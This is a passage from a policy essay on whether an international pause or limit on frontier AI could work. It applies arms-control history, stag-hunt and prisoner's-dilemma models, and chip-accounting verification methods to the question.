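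In their model, one state agrees not to build a new weapon, and its rival rewards it with better terms in their other disputes. The state that promised to hold back could then cheat. If gains and losses in the near future count the same as those today, it will comply when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a month of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects a month of work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught, and k is what a month of secret work costs. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

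If λ is 1%, S is 10 units of value, G is 60 and k is 0.1, the expected gain from a month of cheating is 0.5. The rival can deter it with a 4% chance of detection each month. If better technology doubles λ to 2%, the rival needs a chance of about 9%. Faster weapons programmes therefore require closer monitoring, as do weapons that would shift the balance of power further.

The security requirement sets an upper limit on openness. In the same example, the deal saves about 10 units. If inspections would improve the monitoring state's prospects in a war by more than that, it would do better to attack. The other state foresees this and keeps the inspectors out. A deal is possible only if some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe.

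In the model, if inspectors could learn whether a state was complying and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect detection, a state whose rival breaks the deal is no worse off than if it had never signed, because it learns of the weapon just as early and can respond just as fast. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm.

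An AI pause may leave less room for error, because a country that has stopped its own frontier work has to restart before it can respond to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a two-country pause with this delay. Each country joins only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and deterring it takes more monitoring. With one set of illustrative numbers, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months, which a cap on chips would change. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and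 leaves out the danger of revealing secrets, so Coe and Vaynman's obstacle would be an additional difficulty.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but its officials kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office, which guarded his life as well as hiding the weapons programmes. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

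Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off, the two countries would have avoided war. This claim is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and many American officials wanted Saddam gone in any case.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. The treaties had no inspections and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could see it. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. A factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain refused to admit them. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low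 level", a shortage that was acceptable only while nobody else knew about it. British ministers also worried that France would realise Britain couldn't honour its promise to defend it.

In 1964, American officials proposed a freeze on missiles, but the talks failed. A few years later, the superpowers agreed on similar limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Coe and Vaynman attribute that agreement to spy satellites, which had become available in the meantime.

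They calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases they studied are important, but not what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains. The documents they quote are better evidence, because officials at the time described the dilemma themselves. In a 1951 report, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would uncover more Soviet secrets but also give away more American ones.

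### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Whether inspections are dangerous depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors checking a widely used technology need access to many sites, where they also see much that is unrelated to the inspection.

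| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from 1970, early satellites | Intrusive inspections needed, but tolerable: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Limits possible with spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, spacecraft since 1970 |

Nuclear power shows why arms control can work for a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, if it has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to look inside. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. Non-nuclear states could therefore accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

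Technologies can also move between the boxes. In the early 1960s, civilian and military rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had put its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets stayed on known launch sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change, more than better satellites, made missiles easy to tell from civilian rockets and therefore easier to limit. Spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons, because a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and repeated talks about such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

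Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call the challenges to controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian systems differ mainly in their code, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that governments won't let rivals examine it. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they build, though inspectors would then discover a violation only after the harm was done.

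This is the most serious objection in the arms-control literature to restraint on AI, but it is aimed at a different kind of agreement. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether states could limit military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. MIRI's draft would limit all large training runs, whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not have to tell military AI from civilian AI. A broader ban is easier to check, but it takes away more of what people value. Coe and Vaynman give an example in a footnote about the 1930s. The great powers could have policed a ban on all motor vehicles much more easily than one on military vehicles, but they would have lost their cars and lorries.

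There is also limited evidence for the dead zone. Only five technologies fall in it, and Vaynman and Volpe left out enabling technologies, which only support or improve other weapons. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory beyond the cases they studied. Their point about secrecy still applies to large data centres, which are easy to find but hold commercial and military secrets. Inspectors would therefore have to check training without reading everything else on the machines.

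### Lists of what makes a ban work

Lawyers and policy analysts have asked what successful weapon bans had in common. Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, looks at how effective and novel a weapon is, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds, how much it disrupts military or social life, and how notorious it is.

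Rebecca Crootof's longer list, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), overlaps with his. She finds that bans are more likely to succeed when a weapon is ineffective or has substitutes, resembles weapons that states already regulate, and is not yet part of their forces. It also helps if the weapon causes needless suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and if the public is alarmed. She adds that the ban itself should be clear and narrow in scope, that governments should be committed to it, and that others should be able to identify violations.

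In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth distinguish between states' desire for a limit and their ability to make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, a term that covers cruelty, indiscriminate harm and disruption of society. Whether a limit works depends on how clear it is, whether states can comply, whether others can verify compliance, and how many states have to join. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas draws on the history of nuclear weapons to argue that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get governments to act. He also warns that complex military AI will have accidents even with humans formally in control.

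The clearest point of agreement among the lists is that governments give up weapons they don't much want. Mechanize's founders drew a similar rule from the history of technology, and it is bad news for anyone hoping to limit frontier AI. Crootof, like Scharre and Lamberth, wants a clear prohibition and a way to detect violations. Watts, Crootof and Maas all give some weight to reputation or norms. Crootof thinks a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is not disruptive, while Scharre and Lamberth count disruption as one reason states might want a limit. Both views could be right, since governments fear disruptive technology but also want it.

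Many of the bans behind these lists forbid the use of a weapon in war, where victims and reporters can see a violation, but a limit on AI development would have to work before anyone used the system. The lists also don't weight their conditions, so they can't settle a case where some hold and others fail.

### Eight tests for a path

Together these works support eight tests for a proposed path to restraint on AI, although no single author proposes them all.

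| Test | What the path must show | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Named actors and steps | Who acts first, who must join, and why they would | Scharre and Lamberth |
| Definable object | A limit that all parties would read the same way | Crootof; Vaynman and Volpe |
| Gain for every party | Each is better off inside than outside | Schelling and Halperin; Gan |
| Timely detection | Others notice cheating before it succeeds | Coe and Vaynman |
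| Tolerable intrusion | Monitoring gives away less than the deal is worth | Coe and Vaynman |
| Believable response | Cheaters expect to lose by it | Wagman; Gan |
| Durability | The limit still works as technology changes | Perkovich; Gan |
| Stated end condition | What would lift the limit, and who decides | Anthropic's June statement |

Scharre and Lamberth support only part of the test about actors, the number of states that have to join. The requirement that a plan order its steps comes from the philosophers' point that a plan is feasible only for somebody who can carry it out. Governments find it easier to skip the response test than to meet it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this complaint in his 1961 essay *After Detection—What?*, arguing that catching a violator achieves little if the injured country is unwilling to act. Perkovich supports the durability test by observing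 that a party will be tempted to cheat or leave if the military balance shifts against it after signing.

The end condition has the least support from arms control, because most arms-control treaties are meant to last indefinitely. The parties to a pause, however, expect to resume development.

A path doesn't need to do well on every test, because strength on one can make up for weakness on another. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a state that has little to gain by cheating needs little monitoring. But improving on one test can also hurt another. Closer inspection improves detection but is harder for states to tolerate, and a limit vague enough for everyone to sign makes any violation easy to deny.

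Two well-known treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, show how well the tests work.

| Test | INF Treaty, 1987 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Named actors and steps | Two governments, with three years to destroy the missiles | Any state, with nine months to destroy its stocks |
| Definable object | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Germs and toxins without a peaceful justification |
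| Gain for every party | Each removed a nuclear threat in Europe | Most states gave up weapons they thought of little use |
| Timely detection | Satellites and inspectors | No inspections |
| Tolerable intrusion | Yes, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | Nothing to tolerate |
| Believable response | Each could build missiles again | Complaint to the UN Security Council, where a violator may have a veto |
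| Durability | Weak: only two parties, and inspections ended in 2001 | Wording covers new germs, but science made cheating easier |
| Stated end condition | None | None |

### The missiles in Europe

The INF Treaty does well on most of the tests, and for many years it worked. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Banning the whole class helped, because finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation and inspectors didn't need to count the rest.

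The proposal began as close to a bluff. According to Perkovich, the American defence official Richard Perle persuaded President Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating these missiles, partly because showing interest in arms control would help persuade Congress to fund new weapons. Satellites couldn't track mobile launchers reliably, so the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". Soviet officials refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into American weapons factories.

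In the second round of talks, from 1985, American negotiators asked for continuous monitoring of only one Soviet missile factory. They devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Coe and Vaynman say the trade-off had become mild, and the two countries signed the treaty in December 1987.

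Gray's followers can explain the same events by Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, since a leader who wanted better relations was bound to find inspections less frightening. Vaynman offers a third account, in which doubt mattered more than trust. As long as American officials were sure that Soviet leaders would cheat, a treaty was pointless. Gorbachev's arrival made them less sure, so a treaty with strong monitoring became worth the risk. Three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

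The tests can't show which of these accounts is right, and they would not have predicted the treaty. An analyst who applied them in 1983 would have judged the intrusion intolerable and expected the talks to fail. The talks did fail that year, but they succeeded four years later. The tests assess a proposal under current politics, so a low score is weak evidence about what will be possible after a change of leaders.

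The tests predict the treaty's end better. It bound only two countries, and China went on to build many missiles of the banned types. Russia later developed a banned missile too. The United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Trachtenberg blames Russian cheating for the withdrawal, while Perkovich suggests that Russia may have thought the balance of forces had shifted against it since the treaty was signed in 1987. Both explanations fit the tests. American intelligence detected the missile, but no American response made Russia give it up.

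### The germs nobody inspected

The Biological Weapons Convention fails the tests of a definable object, detection and response. It bans states from developing or holding germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, so whether someone is violating the treaty depends largely on what the fermenter's owner intends. Vaynman and Volpe place modern biotechnology in the dead zone, and the tests imply that somebody will cheat.

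The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. In 2001, the United States rejected other countries' draft proposal to add inspections to the convention. It argued that inspectors would endanger its biological defences and its companies' trade secrets without catching determined cheats, which closely matches the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

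Yet more than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and there is no sign that most of them ever built biological weapons. The tests suggest instead that states would not sign such a treaty, or that most of those that did would ignore it. Vaynman and Volpe treat the convention as the only exception to their rule about the dead zone, and say that its verification problems left it badly flawed.

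The lists of criteria for weapon bans better explain the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, and they can infect the army that releases them. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, before the treaty, partly because American nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. Biological weapons were also notorious, which is one of Watts and Crootof's criteria. Most governments had so little to gain by cheating that they needed little monitoring, but the convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the one large power that badly wanted the weapons.

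Frontier AI is close to the opposite case, since governments and companies want it more than almost any other technology. An agreement to limit its development without good monitoring would therefore mainly resemble the convention's failure with the Soviet Union, which joined and secretly kept its biological weapons program. The precedent is more encouraging for the lowest rung of Amodei's ladder, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, because most governments have already renounced such weapons.

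## Whether each side would be better off holding back

A government may strongly want frontier AI and still have no reason to cheat on an agreement to limit it. If it expected its own superintelligence to kill its citizens, it would be foolish to build one in secret, even if its rivals were holding back. Whether real governments and companies are in that position depends on how they weigh the danger against the value of winning, and on what they expect their rivals to do.

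### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In it, the police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by betraying. So both betray, although both would have gotten shorter sentences if they had both stayed silent. Promising to stay silent wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

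The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers to stay only if the other stays. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Both hunters prefer the one in which they catch the stag.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the parties will cheat on an agreement unless somebody punishes cheating or rewards compliance. In a stag hunt, they only need to be confident that the others are complying. No authority above the United States and China can punish either of them, so whether an agreement between them would hold depends heavily on which game they are in.

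Axios called the AI companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally well be a stag hunt, since slowing down alone is risky in both. The difference is what a party would do if it were sure that everyone else would hold back. In a stag hunt it would hold back too, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer put nearly this question to Demis Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, asking whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, but it didn't commit him to anything, and someone who planned to race would have said the same.

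### Two countries and a 69% threshold

Carlsmith argues that AI may be a stag hunt, using an example with two countries. Suppose you believe the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is going to rush, you should too, since winning means a lower risk and a world order you like better. If your rival is going to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that.

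Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but some illustrative ones make the choice precise. Let a world order led by your country be worth 1, one led by your rival 0.3, a shared one 0.65, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first. Your expected values are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
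| **You rush** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.31 |

This is a stag hunt, because 0.585 is more than 0.5 but 0.12 is less than 0.31. If p is the chance that your rival holds back, you should hold back when

0.585p + 0.12(1 − p) > 0.5p + 0.31(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 69%. The threshold is higher than 50% because trusting a rival who rushes costs you 0.19, while rushing against a rival who would have held back costs you only 0.085. A government with no idea what its rival will do should therefore rush, even though it would rather both held back.

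The threshold is sensitive to the numbers, as a few changes to the example show.

| Change to the example | Hold back, if rival does | Rush, if rival holds back | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Risk is 55% whoever is first | 0.585 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Extinction is worth −1 | 0.485 | 0 | 33% |
| If both rush, either side's failure kills everyone | 0.585 | 0.5 | 11% |
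| All three risks halved | 0.618 | 0.75 | No confidence is enough |
| Rival's order is as bad as extinction, shared order worth 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | No confidence is enough |

The second row matters because each country will probably think its own developers are more careful, and they can't both be right. In the fourth row, humanity survives a race only if both systems turn out safe. The two failures are independent, so the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Carlsmith notes that extra risk of this kind could make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.

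The last two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Someone who thinks AI is half as dangerous, or hates the rival enough, gains by rushing even when certain that the rival will hold back. An agreement then has to lower the payoff from cheating by at least 0.05 in the last row and about 0.13 in the one above it. The original example is also close to being a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one if you think the risk from your own system is below 41.5%, with everything else unchanged.

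### How much danger is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because each side would be tempted to race for a decisive lead and would fear that the other was doing so. The commentator Hunter Ash argued that stopping makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom would be. If winning has a value of W, doom has a value of −D, and neither side building has a value of zero, then rushing against a restrained rival is better than holding back only if the chance of doom is below W ÷ (W + D). The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, but only 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have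 both put the risk at 10% or more.

This formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a party can't lose if its rival is holding back. The essay correctly concludes that fear of defeat never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% confident. Aschenbrenner's fear of secret racing is therefore still a serious objection, but it calls for reassurance about the rival's conduct, and punishment may not be necessary.

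The essay also assumes that a world without superintelligence carries no risk and forgoes no benefits. A reader objected that rapid progress might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believes this puts a very high value on winning.

Two countries also reach either game in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a RAND report, despite its title. In their model, accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first, but imposes a cost on both countries. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

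(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

where A and B are the values of coming first and second, x is the slower country's chance of being first, and c is the shared cost. If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, and accelerating raises the chance of it from 50% to 80%, restraint is stable only if the shared cost is above 3. If accelerating raises the chance only to 55%, a cost above 0.5 is enough. So restraint becomes easier if racing does little to improve a country's chances, even when the prize is enormous.

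Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back until one succeeds. If any breach leads both to race from then on, restraint can last while success still looks distant, provided that slow development leaves both countries better off in the meantime than racing would. When success looks close, a country that cheats has little future cooperation to lose, which favours reaching an agreement early.

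*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety always makes a state less secure if its rival keeps going, so both cut safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from losing control of AI, so it is unsurprising that the states race. The model may fairly describe officials who see defeat as immediate and loss of control as remote, but it gives no reason to think they are right.

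Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race risks war as well as loss of control. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared existential risks, when included in a model of the race, could create conditions for cooperation. Each of these models assumes a danger that both sides recognise, so their agreement is weak evidence about how real governments would act.

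### When one side is behind

The worked example has two evenly matched countries, but the United States is ahead of China. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race with a gap in capability. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

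Suppose the two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the outcome is fairly predictable. In the model, both countries then race if C is below about 1.6, face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. If C is 2 but one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only real chance. A lead that makes restraint safe for the United States could therefore make it unattractive to China. During a "pause" in the model, somebody still builds superintelligence, but more carefully, so the result applies more to pacing than to a halt.

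The laggard's choice also depends on how hostile the two sides are. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Some of these pacts need no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping them. The United States might share medical or scientific AI systems with China, though it would have to be sure they didn't also help China train frontier models.

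### Pessimism that proves itself right

In a stag hunt, a false belief about the other side can become true because people act on it. Suppose two governments would each hold back if they were 69% confident that the other would too, but each is only 60% confident, so both rush. Each then sees the other rushing and concludes that it was right to be suspicious, although both would have kept an agreement. Carlsmith warns that a country may bring this about by repeatedly saying that its opponents will obviously defect. Predicting that China will never slow down therefore affects whether it does, at least if Chinese leaders see the danger.

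Even a little suspicion can start an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two players who almost certainly prefer that neither arm, but who can't rule out that the other is a type who always arms. They found that under some conditions an arms race is then certain. For example, suppose 5% of leaders always rush, and the rest hold back only if they are confident enough that their rival will too, with the confidence they need spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Even if all the rest held back, a leader could be only 95% confident in a rival, so those who need more than 95% rush. That lowers the share holding back to about 90%, so those who need more than 90% rush too, and the share falls to about 86%. The same reasoning repeats until nobody holds back.

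*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* describes the prisoner's dilemma as an extreme case of the stag hunt, in which hostility is so strong that each side fights no matter what the other does. A player who isn't hostile may still fear that the opponent is, or that the opponent thinks the player is hostile.

According to *Arms Races and Negotiations*, if players who always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium with negotiations in which an arms race almost never happens. But promises alone are poor evidence in Carlsmith's example. A country that means to rush gets 0.5 if its rival holds back and 0.31 if its rival rushes, so it wants to persuade its rival to hold back just as much as an honest country does. The parties would therefore want to pay for monitoring, and in Gan's model the cost of monitoring limits how long an agreement lasts.

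### A party that doubts the danger

So far both sides have believed that AI might kill everyone. Carlsmith points out that neither game describes a party that doesn't believe this. Suppose your rival accepts the values in the worked example but thinks that the risk of extinction is zero and that it has a 60% chance of winning a race. It expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 if both rush, and only 0.65 if both hold back. It will rush whatever you do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but unlike a player in that game, it prefers a race to a joint slowdown. Once you know this, your best choice is to rush as well, because you expect 0.31 if you rush and 0.12 if you hold back.

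This rival would prefer a joint slowdown to a race only if you offered it something worth more than 0.07. You would need a further threat or reward to keep it from cheating, since it expects 1 from rushing while you hold back and only 0.65 from complying. A rival who shared your estimate of the danger would need neither. Evidence that persuades a sceptical government of the danger could therefore do more for an agreement than sanctions, but it would have to persuade both governments, whatever each now says about the risk.

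Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the risk in the same way, and list this as a limitation of their model. It is a large limitation, because two governments can see the same accident and disagree about whether it was a warning or a software bug.

### Secrecy and the number of rivals

Other models estimate how dangerous a race becomes once it has started. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses how careful to be. Caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus caution builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. The paper's formulas give the following risks if skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

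| What teams know about skill | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra rivals and greater hostility both make the race more dangerous here. If teams mind a rival's success half as much, the figures in the last row fall to 23% and 45%. But extra rivals make the race safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be a weak one.

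Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, because two closely matched teams then know that a little less caution could decide it. This result depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also allows for luck. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory, because teams that know they are far behind stop taking desperate risks.

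Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed it was behind and hurried to catch up. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had about 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can't have been the only reason for the build-up. Their other historical cases, including the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, also illustrate their model more than they test it.

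Knowing how capable a rival is can make a race worse, but an agreement depends on knowing what the rival is doing, such as whether it has stopped training. Neither paper implies that the parties to an agreement should withhold this second kind of information. As with Coe and Vaynman's arms inspectors, the ideal evaluator would confirm what a rival is doing and reveal nothing else.

### Companies and states

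Each company has more rivals than either country in the example does. The five leading American developers each have four domestic competitors, any one of which could spoil a joint slowdown. If a company needs to be 69% sure that all four will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it must be about 91% sure that each one will.

Companies also have less to lose than countries do. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a company that cares only about its profits, which a disaster would end, and not about other people's lives. The company keeps developing AI as long as its profits grow faster than the risk, even if its rival has stopped. For example, it would continue if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. Real executives may care about other people's lives, but a company that falls behind may also lose its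 investors and go bankrupt, which would end its profits just as a disaster would.

When the risk is high enough that each company would prefer to stop if the other did, the outcome depends on trust and on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Learning faster usually helps, but it can also tempt a company to wait for the other to stop first. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

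In that model, a company that stops can't restart. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets companies slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are possible in between. Faster safety research favours pacing. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Companies might therefore pace themselves without a law, but only if they think the danger is large. This model leaves out the possibility that companies could speed up safety research by spending more on it.

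Rivalry among companies in one country is easier to restrain than rivalry between states, because a government can change the companies' incentives. A law with heavy penalties makes slowing down the best choice even in a prisoner's dilemma, and even for an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary. Between states, any penalty has to come from other states, so an agreement depends much more on each government believing that it would be harmed even if it won the race. Governments are also made up of people whose interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, so a choice that serves the country over decades may still look bad to the president.

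## Whether a breach would be seen and answered in time

A government that would prefer restraint will still hesitate if it might discover a rival's breach too late to respond. It is safe only if it can detect a breach and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. If a secret project would give the rival that lead after ten months, a government that discovers it after six has four months to respond.

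Researchers have studied several ways to detect a breach of an AI agreement. The methods differ in what they can detect and how soon governments could use them.

| Method | What it can observe | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips exist, who owns them and where they should be | Possible now for new chips, with gaps for old ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are where their owners say | Possible now, but takes many inspectors |
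| Checks on declared computing work | What the chips in a known data centre have been doing | Mostly needs years of development |
| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and projects | In use now, with uncertain results |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that a person knows and is willing to reveal | Ready soonest, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips

Chip accounting is practical because production depends on so few companies. These include TSMC, ASML and the only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier AI chips use (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron). Inspectors at the factories could record each new chip and track it to a data centre, where other inspectors would monitor it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this would be enough to control new chips today, because governments could halt production at the few relevant plants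 if everything else failed.

Chips sold before an agreement are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using this data, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder but would still miss about a million chips. That is several times as many as a developer needs to train a frontier model, though the missing chips may well be scattered among many small owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and those it has located house about 15% of the total.

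Satellites can find large data centres, because these need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s if nobody was trying to hide them. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state trying to hide its chips could have secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

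How much damage a hidden site could do depends on where the agreement sets its limit. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s need a little over two days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows in one training run, and more than six years to perform 10²⁷, the limit in *A Narrow Path*. A high limit therefore leaves far fewer hidden sites to worry about, but it also lets developers do much more legally.

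The United States could practise chip accounting before any treaty exists, because it already restricts exports of advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes ways to check where exported chips have gone, which can reveal a violation but can't stop one. Some are well established, such as inspecting data centres by video, and others are new, such as asking an owner at short notice to send back a random chip.

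### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors could begin work almost as soon as they know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could immediately send people to count chips and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Audits that combine surprise visits with constant monitoring to catch deliberate deception are not yet feasible.

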